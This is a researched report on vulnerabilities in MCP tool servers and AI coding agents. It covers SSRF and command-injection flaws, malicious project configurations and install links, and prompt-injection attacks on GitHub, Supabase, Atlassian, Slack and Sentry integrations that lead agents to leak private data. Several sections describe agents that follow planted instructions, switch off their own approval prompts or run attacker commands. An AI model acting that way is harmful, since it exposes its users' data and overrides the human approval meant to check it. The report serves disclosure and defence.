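
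Zero Day Initiative reported the flaws on 3 September 2025 and asked for updates twice that autumn. In December it announced that it would publish them, and the maintainer rejected the report the next day. Zero Day Initiative sent more information in February 2026, then published the flaws on 30 March and 21 April, with no fix available. The only advice it could give users was to restrict their interaction with the product.

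In *Security Architecture*, the maintainer, alexei-led, explains that earlier versions filtered commands, but the project dropped the filters because people could get around them. The server now relies on the permissions attached to the user's AWS account, and on a sandbox or container to protect the machine. The maintainer also assumes that whoever uses the agent is "the same trusted individual who configured the server".

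He is right that a leaky filter can give false confidence, and AWS permissions are a better way to control what an agent may do in the cloud. The 9.8 score is also based on an attacker who can reach the server over a network without logging in. Under the setup instructions on PyPI, the server runs as a local process, which other machines cannot contact directly.

His assumption about users is much weaker, because a trusted person may ask the agent to read an untrusted page, which can then influence the command. releasealert.dev's *alexei-led/cloud-mcp-server* lists a command injection flaw in the same project, rated 9.6, that an attacker exploits this way. The sandbox therefore has to contain hostile commands, but by default it leaves the network open because calls to AWS need it.

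TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* explains that an attacker who can run commands on a cloud machine can request the machine's own cloud credentials, which give access to the rest of the account if their permissions are broad. TrendAI found a similar flaw in an unofficial server for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and says attackers are "now actively targeting" such servers. However, its AWS scenario is hypothetical, and it identifies no victim. The AWS project is fairly small, with 182 GitHub stars when releasealert.dev recorded it.

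### The same SSRF flaw at five organisations

An attacker can sometimes use SSRF to obtain the same credentials without running any command. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found SSRF flaws at five organisations: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. All five have fixed them.

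The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The toolbox cleaned the values that callers supplied, but its web client followed any redirect and did not check which IP address it was contacting. A crafted path could make a legitimate service redirect the toolbox to an internal system. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin and gives the flaw, CVE-2026-14540, a severity score of 8.0. CISA recorded no exploitation, but it made that entry on the day of publication. Four days earlier, Google had published another server-side request forgery flaw in the toolbox. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), that flaw could leak a user's access token or, in some configurations, a more powerful service token.

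A JPMorgan server for searching documentation restricted one of its two web-fetching tools to approved domains but let the other fetch any address it received. Weaviate's fix limited a setting to Google's own hosts. Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account of these cases, including that JPMorgan's security team confirmed the flaw, which Mohiuddin rates as medium severity. Mohiuddin also says that five servers run by US federal bodies, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

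An attacker can use DNS rebinding to get past an address check made before the connection. Mohiuddin's *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026) would therefore require servers to check the IP address at the moment of connection.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December 2026, describes a flaw in the two functions meant to validate addresses in a community-built fetching server. The flaw has a score of 9.2 and no known exploitation, and version 1.2.0 fixes it.

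### Why old bugs recur

Nearly all the developers of these servers had recognised the danger and built some defence. The filesystem server checked paths, the git server had a repository option, the AWS server kept a list of commands, and JPMorgan's team protected one of two tools. The defences failed because they were incomplete or, in the git server's case, because the server did not enforce the option.

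MCP gives developers many chances to make such mistakes. He and colleagues point out that the protocol encourages developers to offer powerful operations as tools, and they classed two-thirds of the 24 flaws they examined as injection, remote code execution or path traversal. Each such tool passes arguments from a model to a file system, a command line or a network. A person writing a helper for their own assistant tends to assume the user is a colleague, as the AWS maintainer did, rather than expect hostile input as the developer of a public website would.

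The way companies deploy MCP servers adds to the risk. According to *Breaking the Control Plane*, the abstract of a TROOPERS conference talk, companies often install these servers as developer tools, leave them listening on every network interface and rarely analyse them as infrastructure. Its main example is a server for Atlassian's workplace software, with more than four million downloads, in which the speakers found critical flaws. Such servers may hold production credentials, so a bug that would be minor in a private script can expose a company's internal systems.

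Servers based on Anthropic's early git reference code could have inherited its flaws, and a copy does not receive the fix when the original does. Briefly's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server*, a summary of Techzine's article, calls every implementation that closely followed the example before 18 December vulnerable, but names none. This inference is reasonable for code copied line by line, but a developer who followed only the general design may have written a proper check.

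The SSRF cases suggest that the flaw did not spread through copied code. JPMorgan copied its server from an AWS project, but according to Stanciuc the original never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the flaw was introduced after the copy. Google's flaw was in a web client within its own toolbox. Mohiuddin's draft cites public reports of SSRF in a fetching server from the reference repository, so some servers could have inherited the flaw from it. But he argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it.

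The five cases fit his prediction. But he was looking for this flaw with a scanner he had written to detect it, so his results cannot show what share of servers have it. They are good evidence that separate teams make the same mistake independently. It is still unclear whether the same is true of the git and filesystem flaws. Finding out would require comparing Anthropic's old code with the servers that other people modelled on it.

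## Code editors and desktop assistants that run commands from configuration

A host starts local MCP servers using a configuration file, where each entry has a name, a command and the command's arguments. For instance, a code editor might use an entry called "database" to start a program that lets the agent query a test database. The editor often runs that command as soon as the user opens the project.

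Many editors keep this file in the project folder, so a colleague who copies the project gets the same tools without any setup. Anyone who can change the file can therefore choose a command that runs on other people's machines. OX Security blamed the SDKs for running whatever command they receive, but the flaws below are in the applications, which trusted entries that the user had not written and sometimes had not seen.

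An attacker can trick the agent into adding an entry to the configuration file, change an entry that the user approved earlier, or give the user a project or link that includes its own entry.

### Agents that edit their own settings

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that Aim Labs, a security research group, carried out on Cursor's built-in agent through Slack. The user has connected Cursor to Slack with an ordinary MCP server. An attacker posts a message in a public channel, and Cursor's agent later fetches it. The message prompts the agent to "improve" Cursor's MCP configuration by adding a server.

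The agent then suggests the edit, and Cursor asks the user to approve it. But Cursor has already saved the edit to disk, and it immediately starts any new server it finds in that file, so the command runs even if the user rejects the edit. Aim Labs used a command that only created an empty file.

MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the official record of this flaw (CVE-2025-54135), describes a narrower problem. Cursor asked before changing an existing configuration file in the project, but not before creating a new one. By this account, the attack worked only in projects that had no MCP configuration yet. Abu lists the corrected version as 1.3 and MITRE lists it as 1.3.9, so the higher number is the safer one to go by. The severity score is 8.6.

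Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. MITRE's record lists the missing approval as the cause, so the patch presumably added an approval step. Prompt injection remains possible. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes it as a separate vulnerability that an attacker would need to exploit first. An agent in an updated copy of Cursor may still propose a malicious entry, which the user has to recognise.

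GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-53773), but in this case the agent turned off its own approval prompts. According to *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, the agent could write project files directly to disk without asking. One of those files held the project's Visual Studio Code settings, including an experimental setting that approved every action automatically. Instructions hidden in a source file told the agent to turn this setting on and then run a command. The command opened a calculator without Copilot asking for confirmation.

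Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and fixed it in its August updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it at about the same time. GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces the assessment in which Microsoft scored the flaw 7.8 and rated exploitation "less likely".

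The August fix does not seem to have removed the cause. In a post of 27 November 2025, collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a researcher using the name Ari_MaccariTA reported bypassing it and said that Microsoft had released another fix, CVE-2025-64660. Embrace The Red had already told Microsoft about other risky files the agent could write, such as the one that defines the editor's automatic tasks. When developers use several agents in one project, one agent can also rewrite another's list of permitted commands. Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve each change before the agent writes it to disk.

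### Approved entries that change later

Cursor asked users to approve each new MCP server in a project. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval only to the name of the server's configuration entry.

Suppose Ben adds a server entry called "build-helper" to a shared project, with a command that prints a line of text. Ana opens the project, sees the prompt and approves the server. A week later Ben, or someone who has taken over his account, replaces the command with one that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. When Ana next updates her copy or opens Cursor, the editor runs the new command without prompting her again, because she has already approved that name. The command runs every time she opens the project, so the attacker gets back in even after she restarts her computer.

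The attacker needs permission to change the shared repository or a way to edit the file on the victim's machine, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*. The main danger is therefore a dishonest colleague or a stolen account. The flaw affects versions up to 1.2.4, and Tenable lists its severity score as 7.2.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers the approval prompt again. This fix removes the cause because the user's approval now applies to the command as well as the name. However, if an approved entry runs a script stored in the project, a collaborator could still rewrite the script without changing the entry, and the prompt would not appear.

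Other companies have declined to make the same fix. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that approvals also remain valid after later changes in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenAI closed the report as informational, and Google closed its report as intended behaviour. Mindgard disagrees with both decisions, and Cursor's fix, which took less than two weeks, supports its view.

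### Projects that run commands when opened

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the command line, reads a settings file from the project folder. *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point (2026), reports three ways a stranger's project could misuse that file.

The researchers began with hooks, which are commands Claude Code runs at fixed moments, such as to format a file after each edit. They wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code in the project, it showed a dialog for confirming that they trusted the folder, with a note that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, expecting another prompt before anything ran, but the calculator opened immediately. Anthropic responded by making the warning more explicit.

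When the researchers turned to MCP servers, they saw the new warning that commands in the project's MCP configuration might run, so they looked for a way to run one before the user could answer. Claude Code had two settings that approved a project's servers in advance, which teams could use to avoid the prompts. These settings could be in the project's own settings file, so whoever wrote that file could approve the project's servers for other users. This time the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it.

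The settings file could also change where Claude Code sent its requests to Anthropic. Claude Code began sending requests before the user had answered the dialog, and each one contained the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account. An attacker could therefore use a project's settings file to redirect these requests to their own server and collect the key.

An attacker with a stolen key can run up a bill and access files that the user's colleagues have uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic let users download only files that Claude had generated, so the researchers asked Claude to generate an exact copy of an uploaded file and downloaded the copy.

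| What the project's settings file did | Reported | Fixed | Severity | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran hooks after a vague trust question | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 8.7 | Clearer warning |
| Approved the project's own MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 8.7 | No server starts before the user approves |
| Redirected requests containing the API key (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 5.3 | No requests before the user trusts the folder |

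The scores come from ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*. According to the blog post *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026), version 1.0.87 fixed the hooks flaw.

Anthropic's fix for hooks only improved the wording of a prompt. Its other two fixes use code to ensure that nothing happens until the user has answered. This helps someone who opens a suspicious project and declines, but does little for someone who accepts, as a developer who has just copied a project to work on it usually will.

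### How much a trust dialog tells the user

In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared the dialogs that four command-line agents show when a user opens a new project. All four can start the project's MCP servers once the user accepts the dialog.

| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list each server? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
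| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code's dialog used to warn about MCP servers in a project, but Adversa AI points out that it no longer does. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* adds that Anthropic also removed an option to trust a folder with MCP disabled. Check Point's researchers saw the explicit warning in 2025, so it seems to have lasted less than a year. Claude Code shows no dialog on automated build servers.

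According to NameOcean's *The Trust Trap*, Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a folder has given informed consent to everything in it, including its MCP servers. Adversa AI accepts the user's decision as a reasonable boundary but doubts that the trust dialog informs users. Adversa AI has the better argument, because Gemini CLI names the servers in its dialog, so a dialog can show this information.

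Requiring separate approval for risky features helps only if every such feature requires it. Codex requires users to review a project's hooks before it will run them, but Datadog Security Labs found that a project could also run commands through its MCP server, which Codex started as soon as the user trusted the folder, before the user had typed anything. In Claude Code, a project could change the list of folders in which the computer looks for programs, so that Claude Code ran a program called "git" from the project instead of the real Git. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* reports tests of Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185, both later than the fixes for Check Point's findings.

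### Links that install a server

Some hosts let a website offer an "install" link for an MCP server. The link opens the desktop application and passes it a complete configuration entry, including the command.

Dive, an open-source host, accepted such links without enough confirmation. A link could add a server or replace an existing one, and the server's command then ran on the user's machine. GCVE (2026) published the flaw, CVE-2026-23523, on 16 January 2026 and lists all versions before 0.13.0 as affected. According to He and colleagues, version 0.13.0 added stronger confirmation, so links can still install servers but the user has a better chance to refuse.

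Cursor already asked users to confirm installations, and *CursorJack* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, examined whether that was enough. Its tests describe Cursor as of 19 January 2026. The researchers sent a phishing email that led to a web page, which opened an install link in Cursor. Cursor displayed the server's name and command and warned that the server would have the user's privileges. When the test user clicked "Install", the command downloaded a program that gave the researchers control of the machine.

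The attack required the user to click a link and approve a dialog, and Proofpoint found no way to do it silently. Proofpoint objected that the dialog looked identical for a malicious server and one from Cursor's own directory, and that a link could use any name, such as "Azure DevOps". Cursor closed the report as out of scope, which was defensible as long as the dialog showed the user the real command.

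Cursor's dialog had earlier left out the command's arguments, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-54133, and Cursor fixed this by displaying them. Utevsky (2026) showed in *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability that turns a “review this PR” click* that an attacker could still hide them. The dialog put the arguments in a single-line box, so the end of a long command was out of view. A user could approve what looked like a request to open the calculator and run something else as well. Utevsky, of Adversa AI, also disguised the install link as an invitation to review a colleague's code.

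Cursor closed both of Utevsky's reports as duplicates, identifying the single-line box as the cause and dating the original report to 27 April 2026. When Utevsky published on 15 July, eleven weeks after that report, the attack still worked in version 3.9.8, the latest at the time. Utevsky proposes a small change, wrapping the text so that the whole command is visible.

Utevsky surveyed other products and found that Visual Studio Code, Windsurf and the terminal application Warp also accept links that can lead to a command being run. Claude Code's links are meant only to fill in a prompt, but before version 2.1.118 an attacker could use one to run commands silently.

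Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a related flaw in Claude Desktop. A link could contain a prompt, which Claude Desktop submitted as soon as the user clicked, before they could read it. The application also collapsed long messages, so an attacker could hide instructions below a harmless opening. Oasis used hidden instructions to send the user's earlier conversations to an attacker's storage.

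Running a program took longer because the attacker had to wait for the user to request one. If the user had installed Anthropic's filesystem server, the hidden prompt could tell Claude to add a "remote debugging" connection to every program it wrote later in the session. The user would then ask for an ordinary script, approve the request to save it, and run it with the attacker's connection inside. The approval prompt doesn't prevent this because the user wants the file change.

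Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2321, and Information Security Buzz reported it on 28 July 2026. A link now fills in the text box but no longer submits the prompt automatically, so the user has to press "send". Users still have to read a long prompt to the end before they send it. Oasis acknowledges that another researcher independently reported the same problem.

### Flaws in Claude Desktop extensions

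Claude Desktop extensions are MCP servers that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. Unlike browser extensions, they run without a sandbox.

The security company Koi found command injection in three extensions that Anthropic wrote for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, which together had more than 350,000 downloads. The Chrome extension, for example, opened a web page by inserting its address into a macOS script without escaping it (marking special characters as plain text). A web page could supply a malicious address through prompt injection, and the user only had to ask a question that led Claude to read that page.

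Koi reported the command injection flaws on 3 July 2025. Anthropic scored them at 8.9 and released complete fixes on 28 August in version 0.1.9, which escapes the input. Escaping it removes the cause of the injection and doesn't depend on the user noticing anything.

Anthropic responded differently to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026. LayerX, a browser security company, created a calendar event called "Task Management" with instructions to download a software project and run its build file. A user then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event through a calendar extension and carried out the instructions through Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands, with both extensions working as designed.

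Anthropic declined to change anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company as saying that the problem "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which servers to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the victim to have allowed the tools to run without prompts.

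LayerX somewhat overstates the attack. It calls the attack "zero-click", and its researcher Roy Paz scored it 10.0. But the victim has to ask Claude to act on the calendar, and under CVSS version 3, a flaw that requires action by the victim can score at most 9.6. The figure of 10,000 users also doesn't measure how many of them had installed a tool that runs commands and switched off its prompts.

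Anthropic's answer is still incomplete, because users who let Desktop Commander run without approval prompts have chosen to trust their own requests to Claude, but not obviously commands from anyone who can add an event to their calendar. Anthropic could require approval for any command after Claude has read text from an outside source, but that would make the assistant less convenient, which may be why it left the choice to users.

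### Which routes real attackers have used

Attackers have set up projects to run commands when opened. Pillar Security describes a malicious commit, or saved change, that an attacker forged in repositories belonging to a developer named Florescu. The commit touched six files, five of which existed only to start the sixth through whichever coding tool the next person used, including Claude Code and Gemini. According to Datadog Security Labs, three malicious npm packages also installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. Pillar Security found the same method in a worm called ChainDrop.

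These attackers did not need the flaws Check Point reported. Claude Code runs a project's hooks by design once the user trusts the folder, so installing the latest version doesn't stop this kind of attack. Developers have to read a project's configuration files before they open it in an agent, as they would read a script before running it.

The evidence for the other routes is still limited to demonstrations. Tenable reports that nobody exploited either Cursor flaw before its disclosure, and Microsoft listed the Copilot flaw as not exploited when it released the fix. Neither statement covers later exploitation. Proofpoint and Utevsky report no attacks through install links. Elomari's *Incident Investigation Report* appears to describe one, but it is a worked solution to an exercise from the training site CyberDefenders. It traces an intrusion from a malicious Cursor server to stolen AWS credentials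 and 16 rented machines mining cryptocurrency.

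## Demonstrations of data theft through official service integrations

Many online services offer an official MCP server so that customers' agents can work with the data stored there. In mid-2025, researchers showed how an outsider could steal private data through the servers for GitHub, Supabase, Atlassian and Slack. The first three companies published their own servers, and Anthropic wrote the one for Slack. The researchers didn't break into a server or steal a password. They put instructions where an agent would read them, and the agent sent the data out with tools that worked as designed. (Asana's exposure of customer data was an access-control bug, with no prompt injection.)

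### A public issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, lets developers keep both public and private repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) shows how an attacker can use such an issue to read a developer's private repositories.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal details. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official server. The agent had access to all the repositories.

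They then opened an issue in the game's public repository, as any stranger could. In it they praised the project, regretted that so few people knew its author, and proposed adding a section about him or her based on the author's other repositories. Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the issue, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the public project. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

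In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the attack, Willison calls the combination that made it possible the "lethal trifecta". The agent can read private data, it reads text that an outsider can write, and it can send data out. The attacker needs all three, so removing any one stops the theft.

Claude Desktop normally asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an owner who read those requests could have noticed Claude opening private repositories after a question about a public one. The attack therefore needs a user who approves requests without reading them or who has chosen "Always Allow", as Invariant Labs believes many do. Users who do read a request may still miss part of it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Claude Desktop had to scroll sideways to see the full values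 in an approval request. Its tests used malicious tool descriptions, but a long pull request could hide private data in the same way.

Invariant Labs reports one successful run on one model and gives no success rate. It sells software that restricts agents, but its first recommendation is to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs, which doesn't require such software.

In August, GitHub (2025) began checking agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access keys. This made such secrets harder to leak, but a salary or a plan to move abroad would still have passed. In December, GitHub (2025) announced a filter for hidden text, on by default, and an optional Lockdown mode. The filter removes invisible characters and similar tricks, so it would have missed Invariant's issue, which was written in ordinary English. Lockdown mode would have blocked the issue because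 it limits what the agent receives in public repositories to text from people who have permission to change the code.

A maintainer who wants help with strangers' bug reports can't use Lockdown mode. The security company Aikido also found that versions up to 1.0.2 could incorrectly determine who had permission to change the code, which let outsiders' text through. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes another flaw, in which a server shared by several people ran everyone's Lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

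The other three demonstrations combined the same ingredients:

| Service | Private data the agent could read | Text an outsider could write | Way out | What the vendor's fix removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Private repositories | Issue on a public repository | Public pull request | Outsiders' text, if the user turns on Lockdown mode |
| Supabase | The whole database | Support ticket | The same ticket | The way out, if the user turns on read-only mode |
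| Atlassian | Internal company records | Support ticket | The same ticket | Nothing (no fix announced) |
| Slack | Local files and Slack messages | Source code or a document | Link preview | Nothing (Anthropic retired the server unpatched) |

### Supabase: a support ticket with access to the database

The company General Analysis set up a test database with Supabase, which provides databases for application developers, and planted instructions in a support ticket, as a customer could. When a developer used Cursor's agent to read the tickets, the agent fetched private data from elsewhere in the database and wrote it into the ticket, where the customer could see it.

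The database used Row Level Security, a set of rules about which records each user may see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) correctly states that MCP doesn't bypass these rules. However, the agent was using an account with higher privileges, so it could fetch records for the customer that the rules stopped the customer from reading directly.

Supabase doesn't name a model in its account of the attack. It notes that clients such as Cursor normally ask for approval before each tool call, so the attack also depends on a developer turning off these prompts or not reading them carefully.

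Supabase first tried to make the model more cautious by wrapping database results in a warning not to follow commands inside them. It also experimented with a second model to detect dangerous content. On Hacker News, a Supabase engineer defended these measures as lowering the risk, and complained that General Analysis had ignored the company's disclosure process and messages. A critic compared the approach to cleaning up a stranger's program and then running it with full trust, which the critic said had "never, ever worked". By September 2025, Supabase had conceded that its guardrails reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

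Read-only mode is a stronger defence. Supabase introduced it to stop agents from deleting or changing data, but it also stops an agent from writing stolen records into a ticket. An agent that can also send email could still leak the records that way. Supabase recommends read-only mode, but users have to turn it on themselves. The company's strongest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. An agent connected only to a test database of invented records has no customer data to leak.

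### Atlassian: an outside ticket and an inside agent

Companies use Atlassian's Jira Service Management to handle support requests. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrated an attack in which an outside user submits a ticket containing malicious instructions. When a support engineer processes the ticket with Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's MCP server, Claude follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions. It collects internal data and writes it back into the ticket, without the attacker ever connecting to the MCP server.

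The researchers, who work for the security company Cato Networks, don't give the version of Claude Sonnet or say which approvals the engineer had switched off. They used a Google search to find companies with public support portals, but having a portal doesn't show that a company's support staff use an agent. In their second scenario, which is hypothetical, an attacker uses a partner's stolen account to spread a malicious link through a company's tickets.

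The attack is not specific to Claude. Snyk Labs (2025) describes how Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs used the Jira connection to hijack Cursor's agent.

In a note to customers, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action". It advises customers to give agents as little access as possible and to require human approval before agents make any change. Customers who follow this advice may remove one of the conditions the attack needs, but Atlassian announced no change to its server.

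The "customer-elected" argument is weaker for Rovo, Atlassian's own agent. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise tickets. Without asking for approval at any point, Rovo adds the contents of tickets and internal documents to a web address on the attacker's site, then opens the address. The attacker reads the data in the site's logs.

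Atlassian built both Rovo and its tools. The attack worked even when an organisation had turned off web search, because Rovo could still open web pages. A customer could reasonably have expected that setting to keep them safe. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian had not fixed it when PromptArmor published more than two months later.

### Slack: a link preview that carries data out

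Anthropic's Slack MCP server let an agent read and post messages. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack fetches the page to show a preview. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic's Slack MCP Server Vulnerable to Data Exfiltration* explains how an attacker can use that request to steal data. Through prompt injection, the attacker gets the agent to post a link to the attacker's website with private data in the address. Slack then requests the page, which sends the data to the attacker without anyone clicking the link.

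A user might allow an agent to post to one private channel without asking, reasonably assuming that only colleagues will see the messages, but link previews can expose data in those messages to outsiders. In one test, invisible characters in a source file led Claude Code to post a link containing an API key from the developer's machine. In another, Claude Desktop summarised a document and leaked the latest message from a different Slack channel. Both applications normally ask before using a tool, so these attacks also require the user to allow posting in advance or approve the message.

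Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, possibly for unrelated reasons, and did not patch it. Two lines of code to turn off link previews would have stopped data from leaking this way. Developers were still downloading the server about 14,000 times a week, and anyone who kept using it had to make the change themselves.

### Similar attacks on newer agents

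In July 2026, more than a year after Invariant's demonstration, the security company Noma reported a very similar attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* reports that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and extract data from its private ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agents ran on Claude or Copilot, could read repositories across the organisation, and posted the data as public comments. GitHub lists sorting new issues as one use for these workflows, so an agent may read the attacker's text when nobody is watching.

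The best evidence on newer agents comes from an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and applications. Sites send these reports with a key visible in their public code, so anyone can send a fake report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes one containing a command disguised as Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent reads the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command, which can send the developer's access keys to the attacker.

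Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet counted more than 100 agents that acted on its fake errors, some of them at outside organisations, which is much stronger evidence than a single run on a test account. Its figure of 2,388 exposed organisations is weaker evidence, because it counts organisations with a usable public key, some of which may not have connected an agent to Sentry.

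Noma's and Tenet's results show that agents from several companies were still following outsiders' instructions in mid-2026. Because both attacked different products and used different text than the 2025 researchers did, it remains unknown from these results whether a newer Claude would follow the instructions in Invariant's original issue.

### Who should prevent the theft

Researchers and vendors disagree about who should fix the problem. Invariant Labs considers GitHub's server code sound. It says the weakness is in the surrounding agent system and that GitHub can't fix it alone. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that users can avoid the attack by checking each action. Atlassian points to its customers' choices. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined a fundamental fix as "technically not defensible" and instead blocked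 one specific piece of attack text. Tenet attributes the weakness to the models, but according to Embrace The Red, Anthropic doesn't regard its models' tendency to obey invisible text as a vulnerability.

Better models may follow fewer malicious instructions, but a service can't yet rely on a model to refuse every time. Users can protect themselves more reliably by limiting a token's access, since a token that covers only one public repository gives an attacker nothing private to steal, but many won't do this. Supabase first disputed how General Analysis had set up its test, then accepted that people who build applications alone with AI often work directly on their live database, with no security team to stop them.

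Vendors should therefore do more than offer advice. They choose the default settings, and they know about behaviour that users can't easily see, such as Slack's link previews or Rovo's ability to open pages even when web search is turned off. GitHub and Supabase built useful protections, but users have to turn on the strongest ones themselves.

Sentry's position is easier to defend because it has to accept reports from the browsers of unknown visitors, and a fake report can arrive with the same public key as a real one. The host application is a better place to stop that attack. Supabase recommends CaMeL, a design for companies that run their own models. In CaMeL, one model reads the untrusted text and another controls the tools, so the text can't directly choose what the agent does.

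### Why these attacks often have no CVE

The GitHub attack is a poor fit for a CVE record, which suits flaws that a later version can correct, such as a bad check on file paths. The server in that attack worked correctly when it delivered an issue and opened a pull request. CVE coverage of hosted services such as Rovo is also patchy, because the vendor often decides whether to issue a CVE for its own product and has little reason to issue one for behaviour it considers the customer's choice or the model's fault. PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI*, a catalogue entry for the Atlassian demonstration, lists no linked CVEs.

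The Slack server left link previews on, which was a specific fault that a developer could correct. Even so, Embrace The Red understood that Anthropic would not publish a CVE, and VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-34072 instead. GCVE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) dates the record to 2 July 2025 and gives the exploitation status as proof of concept. The Cursor and Copilot flaws that began with prompt injection also received CVEs, because in each case the agent could change a sensitive file without approval, which the developer could prevent.

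Vendors sometimes accept a report and still issue no CVE. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub with text on GitHub. Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, cites The Register as reporting that all three companies paid Guan a bounty but none issued a CVE or a public advisory. Users of older versions therefore got no warning.

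CVE counts omit many attacks of this kind. The two flaws in GitHub's Lockdown mode are easier to record than the attack the mode is meant to prevent, because a later version can fix them. A different problem with the AI Incident Database is that it includes Invariant Labs' post among its reports, although no real attacker took part.

### Thefts by real attackers

No public report confirms that a criminal has stolen data through any of these integrations. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that there had been no reported leaks of customer data through MCP, and a year later Cross found no confirmed use of the GitLost attack.

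Criminals are interested in the method, though. In April 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that researchers had found ten prompt injection payloads in the wild that targeted AI agents. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These reports are evidence of preparation and attempts, but not of a successful theft. Some thefts would also be hard to notice. Invariant's attack left a public pull request, but a Rovo user who reopened the conversation would see only the suggested ticket updates.

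Agents have also exposed real companies' data without an attacker's involvement. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents published internal screenshots, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations. The agents had access to private data and could publish it, so filtering text from outsiders would not have prevented the leak.

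## Exposures at companies that host tool servers

When a company runs an MCP server for its customers, a fault in that server can expose their data without any attacker or malicious text. Asana, which makes project management software, found such a fault in June 2025. Smithery and Composio, which run tools or hold credentials for other people's agents, had more serious failures. Researchers found the way into Smithery, and an attacker found the way into Composio.

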